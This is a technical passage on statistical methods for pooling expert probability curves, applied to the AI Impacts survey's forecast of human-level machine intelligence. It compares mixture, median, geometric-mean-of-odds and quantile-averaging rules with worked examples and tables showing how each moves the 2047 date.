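An HLMI date from the 2024 survey may not be directly comparable with 2047, because the analysis may have changed even though the questions have stayed almost identical from year to year. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to analyze future surveys with the new code, which can combine answers by the mean or the median and can merge HLMI with FAOL. With Adamczewski's preferred settings, the code gives 2073 for the 2023 answers. If the next published date came from those settings, readers could mistake the effect of the new method for a change in researchers'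 opinions.

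## Choosing a rule for combining the curves

The mixture is one of several ways to combine the fitted curves. In the reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski sorts pooling rules by direction. A vertical rule, such as the mixture, fixes a year and combines everyone's probabilities for that year. A horizontal rule fixes a probability, such as 50%, and combines the years in which people's curves reach it. Even an ordinary average can give very different dates depending on the direction.

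### The alternatives and their formulas

As before, Fᵢ(t) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years. Its inverse, Tᵢ(p), is the number of years at which that probability reaches *p*.

Median pooling is vertical and takes the middle of everybody's probabilities at each year:

F(t) = median of F₁(t), F₂(t), …, Fₙ(t).

The geometric mean of odds is also vertical. An event with probability *p* has odds of p / (1 − p), so 80% means odds of 4 and 50% means odds of 1. The rule multiplies all *n* odds together and takes the *n*-th root:

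F(t) / [1 − F(t)] = { Π Fᵢ(t) / [1 − Fᵢ(t)] }^(1/n).

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. On this scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 50% to 9%, so a change between two very small probabilities can change the average a lot.

The mean of years and the geometric mean of years are horizontal:

T(p) = (1/n) Σ Tᵢ(p) and T(p) = [Π Tᵢ(p)]^(1/n).

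Each formula gives a year for every probability, and plotting the pairs produces the pooled curve.

### Three respondents

Suppose three respondents have exponential curves, which are gamma curves with *k* = 1, and reach 50% after 10, 20 and 100 years. If mᵢ is a person's 50% date, counted in years from the survey, then

Fᵢ(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/mᵢ) and Tᵢ(p) = mᵢ × log₂[1 / (1 − p)].

The five rules give these waits in years:

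| Pooling rule | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 2.9 | 23.2 | 175 |
| Median | 3.0 | 20 | 66 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0 | 24.0 | 69 |
| Mean of years | 6.6 | 43.3 | 144 |
| Geometric mean of years | 4.1 | 27.1 | 90 |

After 23.2 years the three probabilities are 80%, 55% and 15%, which average 50%. After 24 years the three odds are 4.28, 1.30 and 0.18. Their geometric mean is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. The horizontal rules use only the dates at which each curve reaches 50%. The mean of 10, 20 and 100 years is 43.3 years, and the geometric mean is 27.1 years. The three curves never cross, so the median is the middle person's curve, which reaches 50% after 20 years.

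All the rules except the mean of years give a 50% date 20 to 27 years away. Their 90% dates differ much more. The mixture takes 175 years to reach 90% because the late respondent's probability has to reach 70% first.

Now suppose that the late respondent is far more sceptical and gives a 50% date of 10,000 years:

| Pooling rule | 50% date, late respondent at 100 years | 50% date, late respondent at 10,000 years |
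|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| Median | 20 | 20 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24.0 | about 55 |
| Mean of years | 43.3 | 3,343 |
| Geometric mean of years | 27.1 | 126 |

The mixture moves by less than six years, and would move only to 29.0 years even if this person were certain that HLMI would never arrive. The mean of years becomes useless, because its pooled curve gives HLMI a 1.4% chance after 67 years, when two of the three respondents give it at least 90%.

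The geometric mean of years is less sensitive to a single extreme answer. In a group of three, multiplying one answer by 100 multiplies the mean by the cube root of 100, or about 4.6. In a group of 1,714, it multiplies the mean by only about 1.003. But one answer of zero years would make the mean zero, and one answer of "never", taken literally, would make it infinite.

### Zeros, ones and caps

The geometric mean of odds has a similar weakness. If one person's probability is exactly 0 or 1, the pooled probability takes that value regardless of the other answers, and if the group contains both a 0 and a 1, the result is undefined. Adamczewski found that for nearly every year, many of the survey's fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1, so the rule can't combine them as they stand.

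Computer arithmetic causes part of this problem. Standard number formats can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so probabilities near 1 get rounded to certainty sooner than probabilities near 0. Storing the numbers differently could fix the rounding, but not the answers of 0% or 100% that many respondents typed themselves.

One remedy is to winsorise the probabilities, replacing any value beyond a chosen limit with that limit. With caps at 10% and 90%, the respondent whose 50% date is 10,000 years away counts as giving a 10% chance, or odds of 1/9. The other two respondents' odds then have to multiply to 9 for the pooled probability to reach 50%. This happens after 27.4 years, when their odds are 5.68 and 1.58, which is close to the mixture's 28.9 years.

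The limit is hard to justify, though, and it largely determines the date. Caps at 1% and 99% give about 47 years instead of 27.4. Caps at 0.1% and 99.9% leave the result at about 55 years, because the sceptic's probability is already above 0.1% when the pooled curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski considers the choice too subjective for a headline result and uses winsorising only to explore the data.

Even without zeros, pooling by odds would make the fitted curves matter more, because errors in a gamma curve's tails could noticeably shift a geometric mean of odds while hardly affecting an average of probabilities. As mentioned earlier, some gamma curves badly misstate a respondent's odds. If 15% of the curves had odds 13 times too high in the same year, the pooled odds would be about 1.5 times too high (13^0.15), and a pooled probability that should be 50% would come out at almost 60%.

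### Why the median is the same in both directions

Adamczewski chose the median for the reanalysis because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability at each year or the middle year at each probability. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but had not looked for a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) had already shown that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

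The proof is short if the number of respondents is odd, say 2r + 1, and every curve rises continuously without flat stretches, as gamma curves do. For any probability *p*, let *t* be the median of the years in which the curves reach *p*.

1. At least r + 1 curves reach *p* at or before *t*. Since the curves only rise, these people's probabilities at *t* are at least *p*.
2. At least r + 1 curves reach *p* at or after *t*, so these people's probabilities at *t* are at most *p*.
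3. If at least r + 1 of 2r + 1 numbers are no smaller than *p*, and at least r + 1 are no larger, the middle number is *p*.

The median probability at year *t* is therefore *p*, and both methods give the same curve. Taylor and Meng (2023) prove in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that taking the median along any downward-sloping line across the chart also gives this curve.

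The survey has an even number of HLMI curves (1,714), so each median is the average of the two middle values, and the vertical and horizontal medians can differ slightly. If there were only two people, with 50% dates 10 and 20 years away, the vertical median would reach 50% after 13.9 years and the horizontal median after 15. In a sample as large as the survey's, the two middle values are normally so close that the choice makes no practical difference.

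Agreement between the directions is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the median is accurate. The median also behaves like a majority vote. If 51 people are certain HLMI will arrive by 2050 and 50 are certain it won't, the median gives a 100% chance. If one of the 51 changes sides, the median falls to 0%, while the mixture only moves from 50.5% to 49.5%.

As a compromise, the analyst can discard some of the lowest and highest probabilities for each year and average the rest. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes a version of this called exterior trimming. Discarding as many values as possible from both ends leaves the median, so the analyst can get a result between the median and the mixture by choosing how many to discard.

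### Why an average can be too cautious

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated.

An example shows why. An event has a 50% chance of happening, and two researchers run separate tests, each of which gives the right answer 80% of the time. A researcher whose test is positive says 80%, and one whose test is negative says 20%. Both are well calibrated. When both tests are positive, the average is 80%, but the correct probability is

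(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%.

When two researchers both say 80% and each has evidence the other lacks, their average is still 80%, as if they had only one piece of evidence between them. Median pooling and the geometric mean of odds have the same flaw, since they also return 80% when everybody says 80%.

Forecasters sometimes correct for this by "extremising", or raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the example, squaring the odds of 4 gives 16, which is the correct 94%. The right power depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If both researchers had read the same test result, 80% would already be right. AI researchers read many of the same papers and use many of the same systems, so treating 1,714 of them as independent sources would give far too confident a forecast.

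Ranjan and Gneiting suggest a more flexible correction, which adjusts the averaged probability using a curve from the beta family. An analyst would normally choose the adjustment by comparing past forecasts with what happened, but there is no such record for HLMI because it happens at most once.

The theorem also gives some support to the median. Hora and colleagues found that the median is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* adds that averaging probabilities tends to make the combined forecast more underconfident as the experts' central estimates spread apart, and the survey's are very far apart.

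But these results assume that each expert is well calibrated, and the 17-year gap between answers under the survey's two framings gives reason to doubt that. If individual researchers are overconfident, the mixture's extra width may partly correct for it.

### The dispute over averaging years

Statisticians take the mean of years seriously for other quantities, although it looks unusable in the three-person example. They usually call it averaging quantiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) showed that it produces a distribution with the same mean as the mixture and a smaller variance. In the original example, with 50% dates of 10, 20 and 100 years, both pooled curves have a mean wait of 62.5 years. The standard deviation is 103 years for the mixture and 63 years for the mean of years.

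Lichtendahl and colleagues also tested the two methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better there, both when the averaged probabilities were too confident and when they were too cautious.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, came to the opposite conclusion after examining 49 studies in which experts judged uncertain quantities. Averaging the experts' quantiles gave narrow ranges, and the true values fell outside them too often. Statistical tests rejected the accuracy of the averaged quantiles at the 5% level in 28 of the studies and at the 0.1% level in 15. Accurate forecasts would be expected to produce only two or three rejections at the 5% level and probably none at the 0.1% level.

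Evidence from other applications is also inconclusive. Taylor and Meng describe two studies of electricity prices in which averaging probabilities was more accurate, a third in which averaging quantiles was, and a study of wave heights in which the methods did about equally well. They propose averaging the curves along a sloping line, between the vertical direction used to average probabilities and the horizontal direction used to average quantiles, and choosing the slope from past data. They tested this on weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The organisation that collected those forecasts averaged quantiles at first, then switched to the median in July 2020 and to a weighted average of quantiles in November 2021.

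Averaging years directly would work poorly for HLMI, because a few enormous answers would dominate the result. The geometric mean of years is a better way to apply the idea, because it averages quantiles of the logarithm of the wait, a scale on which 10, 100 and 1,000 years are equally spaced. Cooke's warning about overconfidence may still apply, since the surveyed researchers were making the kind of expert judgment examined in the 49 studies, with even less feedback to learn from.

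### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds object that averaging probabilities discards information from people who are very confident. Adamczewski illustrates this with an event to which one expert gives a 1% chance and another gives 10%. If the first expert lowers their estimate tenfold, to 0.1%, the average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

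Whether this is an improvement depends on why someone gave the low number. An expert who has seen decisive test results may have good reason to say 0.1%, and the pool should reflect that. A survey respondent who types a very small number may just mean "very unlikely". The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same pair of 1% and 10% but recommends the ordinary average for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust. That is the same situation as picking a respondent at random.

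Another argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the group pools its forecasts before or after hearing new evidence, provided its members agree on how much the evidence should change the odds. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. For example, if both experts agree that a discovery should triple the odds of the event, tripling each person's odds also triples their geometric mean. The mixture lacks this property. Averaging 1% and 10% first and then tripling the odds gives 14.9%, while tripling each person's odds first gives 2.9% and 25%, which average 14.0%.

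The property holds only if everyone agrees on how strong the evidence is. People with different timelines disagree about the strength of even the most basic evidence, that time has passed without HLMI arriving. Take the three respondents with 50% dates of 10, 20 and 100 years. With an exponential curve, the remaining wait stays the same however long you have already waited, so after 20 years without HLMI each person would still give the same number of further years. The next table compares pooling their curves again at that point with updating the original pooled curve.

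| Rule | Further years to 50%, pooling again | Further years to 50%, updating the old pooled curve |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 23.2 | 39.0 |
| Geometric mean of odds at each year | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| Geometric mean of densities | 18.75 | 18.75 |

The mixture's estimate rises to 39 years because the early respondent's forecast now looks less credible and loses weight. One can defend that change as learning from experience, whereas pooling again gives everyone equal weight regardless of their track records.

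Only the last row is consistent. It uses the logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the respondents' probability densities (the curves that show how likely HLMI is to arrive at each moment) and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. But with geometric means, the result depends on what the analyst combines. Combining the densities gives a 50% date of 18.75 years, while combining the yes-or-no odds at each year gives 24.0. The mixture avoids this problem because averaging the three densities gives the same result as averaging the three cumulative curves, so an analyst who cares only about whether HLMI arrives by a given year can ignore all the other detail.

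When there are at least three possible outcomes, the only pooling rules that have both properties give all the weight to one person. An analyst therefore has to decide which property matters more, or whether either matters much for a survey meant to describe what researchers think.

Accuracy tests on short-term questions mildly favour the geometric mean of odds. Across 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, it had an average squared error of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean of probabilities. Giving more weight to recent predictions mattered more than the choice of rule and reduced those errors to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122. Metaculus users can revise their predictions as new information arrives and learn from earlier results. The survey's respondents gave one answer each about an event that could be decades away, so these small differences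 may not hold for HLMI.

### What recent expert panels do

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts, skilled forecasters and the public about AI since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It uses more than one pooling rule. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports medians for most headline forecasts from its 339 experts. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of work hours in the United States by 2030. This is the median of the numbers experts typed, so it requires no fitted curves.

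The panel switches to averages when the answers have to add up to 100%, because their medians may not. For example, experts divided their probability between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and on average they gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress. If three people each assign 60%, 30% and 10% to three scenarios, and every scenario gets each number once, all three medians are 30% and their total is 90%.

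Murphy and colleagues measure the overall spread of opinion with nearly the same method as the 2023 survey. They fit a gamma or beta distribution to each person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and combine the distributions into a mixture. For AI-assisted work hours, the middle half of the mixture runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, while the middle half of the experts' central estimates runs from 9% to 30%. The mixture is wider because it also includes each person's uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues cite the result by Ranjan and Gneiting to warn that mixing distributions isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

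In these questions, the choice between a median and a mixture has little effect on the central forecast. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in 2030, and the middle of the mixture was 19.2%. For AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, the figures were 25% and 22.8%. The answers are all percentages, so no single one can dominate the result.

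LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Because this definition excludes physical work, the results aren't directly comparable with the HLMI forecast. LEAP also asked separately whether AGI will arrive and when, which the 2023 survey did not do for HLMI.

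The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's 50% date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A reader who hears only "2050" could miss this condition. Someone who held all of these median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%), and their overall chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

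## Measuring how far the rule moves 2047

To measure how much the pooling rule affects the real HLMI forecast, an analyst has to change the rule and keep everything else the same. The easiest way is to look at one framing at a time, because the two framings give dates 17 years apart, and that gap could hide the rule's effect or be mistaken for it.

### The middle answer in each framing

The median of the answers respondents typed put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years in the fixed-probabilities group and at 40 years in the fixed-years group. Each is a point on its group's median-pooled curve and doesn't depend on a fitted distribution, whereas the mixture's dates come from the gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted.

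| Group | Mixture reaches 50% | Median reaches 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 17 years (2040) | 20 years (2043) | 3 years |
| Fixed years | 34 years (2057) | 40 years (2063) | 6 years |

Within each framing, the median gives a somewhat later date than the mixture. Part of the difference could come from the gamma curves, since only one column uses them. For the fixed-years group, a straight line through the raw averages reaches 50% after 35.4 years and a parabola after 33.5, so the median is still about five or six years later when neither uses gamma curves. The same check isn't possible for the fixed-probabilities group, because its members' probabilities apply to different years.

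The framing also matters slightly more under the median, which puts the two groups' 50% dates 20 years apart, compared with 17 under the mixture.

### The median curve for the whole sample

In the reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski plots the mean and the median of the HLMI curves together. Both lines use the original gamma distributions, so only the pooling rule differs. The median starts below the mean, so it reaches low probabilities later, but it then overtakes the mean and reaches high probabilities sooner. Adamczewski found the same pattern for FAOL and for all four occupations in the survey. In every case, the median also gave a more confident forecast, with the probability concentrated in fewer years.

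Adamczewski rates the numerical effect of switching to the median as "high", but notes that the reanalysis gives a 50% date for HLMI very similar to the published one. The two curves cross near the middle, so the switch moves the 10% and 90% dates much more than the 50% date.

The reanalysis shows the HLMI median as a line on a chart and doesn't list its dates. The typed answers still narrow them down, as long as each person's curve passes through that person's answers:

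| Probability of HLMI | Mixture | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | between 2028 and 2033 |
| 50% | 2047 | between 2043 and 2063, probably around 2050 |
| 90% | after 2123 | 2123 at the latest |

We can give ranges for 10% and 50% because the median of a combined sample always lies between the medians of its two groups. The median curve reaches 10% after 5 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 10 years in the fixed-years group, so the median curve for both groups combined must reach 10% between 2028 and 2033.

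The limit for 90% takes another step. At least 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 90% chance of HLMI within 100 years. At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave a chance of 95% or more within 40 years, and their probabilities can't fall after that. Together, these people make up at least

(0.85 × 875 + 0.15 × 837) / 1,712 ≈ 50.8%

of the sample. More than half of the respondents therefore give HLMI at least a 90% chance by 2123, so the median must be at least 90% by then. The mixture reaches only 80% in 2110. It took 63 years to climb there from 50% and is still flattening, so it could hardly gain more than another six points by 2123.

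The estimate of 2050 is rougher because it assumes that the answers lie evenly between the published percentiles and that the shares of respondents change steadily between the dates on the form. Under these assumptions, about 59% of the fixed-probabilities group and 41% of the fixed-years group would give HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 28 years. Together they make up half of the full sample, which puts the median's 50% date at about 2051.

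The true date is probably a little earlier, because researchers like round numbers. Many may have typed exactly 20 years or exactly 50%, and all of them count as having reached 50% by those dates. Using the median therefore seems to move 2047 by no more than about four years, which fits Adamczewski's description of the dates as very similar.

Readers can calculate the exact year with the code in tadamcz's repository, where the pooling rule is a single setting. The code offers five rules, five families of curves and three measures of fit. Analysts could also use it to see how the rule affects later rounds, such as the 2024 survey reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

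The reanalysis's main result is a 50% chance by 2073, but nearly all of the shift from 2047 comes from adding the FAOL answers, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of using the median.

### Why the two curves cross

A confident minority makes the mixture rise early and the remaining sceptics make it approach 100% late, but neither group moves the median much.

Adamczewski's histograms show this most clearly for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give very low probabilities and a few give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the curves form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. By 2200 the median is higher than the mean, and by 2500 most curves are near 100%, but a sizeable minority still keeps the mean far below the median. The HLMI curves show a milder version of the same pattern, without two such distinct clusters.

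The raw HLMI answers show part of the same process. In the fixed-years group, the mean is above the median by 8.3 percentage points at 10 years, 4.7 at 20 and 4.6 at 40. The mean and median have therefore not crossed by 2063, the last date on that form.

In the fixed-probabilities group, the crossing must come between 20 and 50 years after the survey. At 20 years the median is 50% and the mixture has already passed that level. At 50 years the median is 90%, but the mean can be at most 89%. At least 15% of the group gave a chance of 50% or less by then and another 35% gave 90% or less, so even if everybody else were certain, the mean would be

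0.15 × 50% + 0.35 × 90% + 0.50 × 100% = 89%.

The mean and the median summarize the same answers, so the median's narrower range of dates comes from the rule and doesn't show that any researcher is more confident. Someone who prefers the median needs a reason to give less weight to the minority at each end, such as evidence that those people are less accurate, which the survey doesn't provide.

### Why the geometric mean of odds gives no date

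Adamczewski could not get a usable curve from the plain geometric mean of odds, because so many of the fitted curves are effectively at 0 or 1.

Because computers round probabilities near 1, a single respondent could decide the result. Suppose someone gave 1, 2 and 3 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Within 20 years, this person's gamma curve would be so close to 1 that the standard number format would store it as exactly 1. The pooled probability would then be 100% regardless of the other 1,713 respondents' answers, unless another curve was exactly 0. With exact arithmetic, replacing an answer of 50% with this curve would raise the pooled odds by only about 2%. An equally extreme sceptic would not cause this problem.

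The zeros that respondents typed are harder to handle. At least 15% of the fixed-years group, or about 126 people, gave HLMI a 0% chance of arriving within ten years, so taking their answers literally leaves no usable figure for 2033.

Gamma curves are always above zero after the start date, so they turn a typed 0% into a small positive number, but the answer doesn't indicate how small that number should be. Suppose one family of curves gave each of these 126 people a probability of one in a thousand for 2033, and another gave each of them one in a billion. The pooled odds would be 2.8 times as high with the first family as with the second. If the first produced a pooled probability of 20%, the second would produce 8%. The same change would move the ordinary average by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

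The geometric mean of odds would therefore need much better information about very small probabilities than three typed numbers can provide.

### Capping the extreme answers

Adamczewski also plotted the geometric mean of odds with winsorised probabilities, but the reanalysis gives no dates for those curves.

The cap sets the odds assigned to anyone who typed 0%, which are 1 to 10 under a cap of 1:10 and 1 to 100 under a cap of 1:100. For 2033, each tenfold loosening of the cap cuts the fixed-years group's pooled odds by almost 30% through these zeros alone (10^−0.15 ≈ 0.71). Answers of 100% would have the opposite effect, but fewer than 15% of the group can have typed 100% if the answer at the 85th percentile was only 50%.

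Adamczewski compared the charts informally and found that the mixture looks much like the geometric mean of odds with a cap of about 1:10, for both HLMI and FAOL. This cap limits probabilities to between about 10% and 90%, which Adamczewski considers an extreme amount of capping. The fixed-probabilities framing asked people for their 10% and 90% dates, so it would be odd to treat those probabilities as too extreme to trust.

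That argument is stronger against stricter caps. Caps at 10% and 90% leave unchanged the three probabilities presented to the fixed-probabilities group. They affect only the parts of each curve beyond those probabilities, which the survey didn't ask that group about. But they override some answers from the fixed-years group, including all the typed zeros.

The two rules also treat individual respondents differently, even though their final curves are similar. If a respondent lowers a probability from 10% to 0%, the mixture falls by as much as it would for a change from 50% to 40%, but the capped geometric mean doesn't change.

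The published percentiles allow a rough check of Adamczewski's finding. The next table assumes that the fixed-years answers lie evenly between those percentiles, with the lowest at 0% and the highest at 100%:

| Rule | By 20 years | By 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 38% | 51% |
| Geometric mean of odds, caps at 10% and 90% | 36% | 51% |
| Geometric mean of odds, caps at 1% and 99% | 31% | 54% |

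The first two rows are close, as Adamczewski found. The real averages were 34.7% and 54.6%, so the assumption is off by about three points. It also leaves out the clusters of people who typed exactly 0% or 100%. Including them would make the looser caps matter more.

Loosening the caps lowers the probability at 20 years and raises it at 40, which makes the curve steeper. As with the median, this changes the early and late parts of the curve much more than the 50% date. Linear interpolation between the two columns gives 50% after about 38 years in the first two rows and 37 in the third. This calculation covers only one framing, so it can't give a date for the whole sample.

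Adamczewski did not apply the geometric mean of years either, for similar reasons. In the fixed-probabilities group, it would probably give a 50% date close to the one the median gives, because the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of respondents' answers (7, 20 and 50 years) are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

### The choices compared

Except where noted, each row starts from the published method and changes one choice. The effects can't simply be added, because changing the framing or definition also changes how lopsided the answers are.

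| Choice | Alternative | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | Gamma curves, mixture, both framings, HLMI | 2047 |
| Fit | Another family of curves, or log loss | Almost unchanged |
| Pooling rule | Median | Very similar, roughly 2047 to 2051 |
| Pooling rule | Geometric mean of odds, no caps | No usable date |
| Pooling rule | Geometric mean of odds, caps of about 1:10 | Close to 2047, judging by the charts |
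| Framing | Fixed probabilities only | 2040 |
| Framing | Fixed years only | 2057 |
| Definition | FAOL instead of HLMI | 2116 |
| Definition, pooling rule and fit | HLMI and FAOL merged, median, flexible curves | 2073 |
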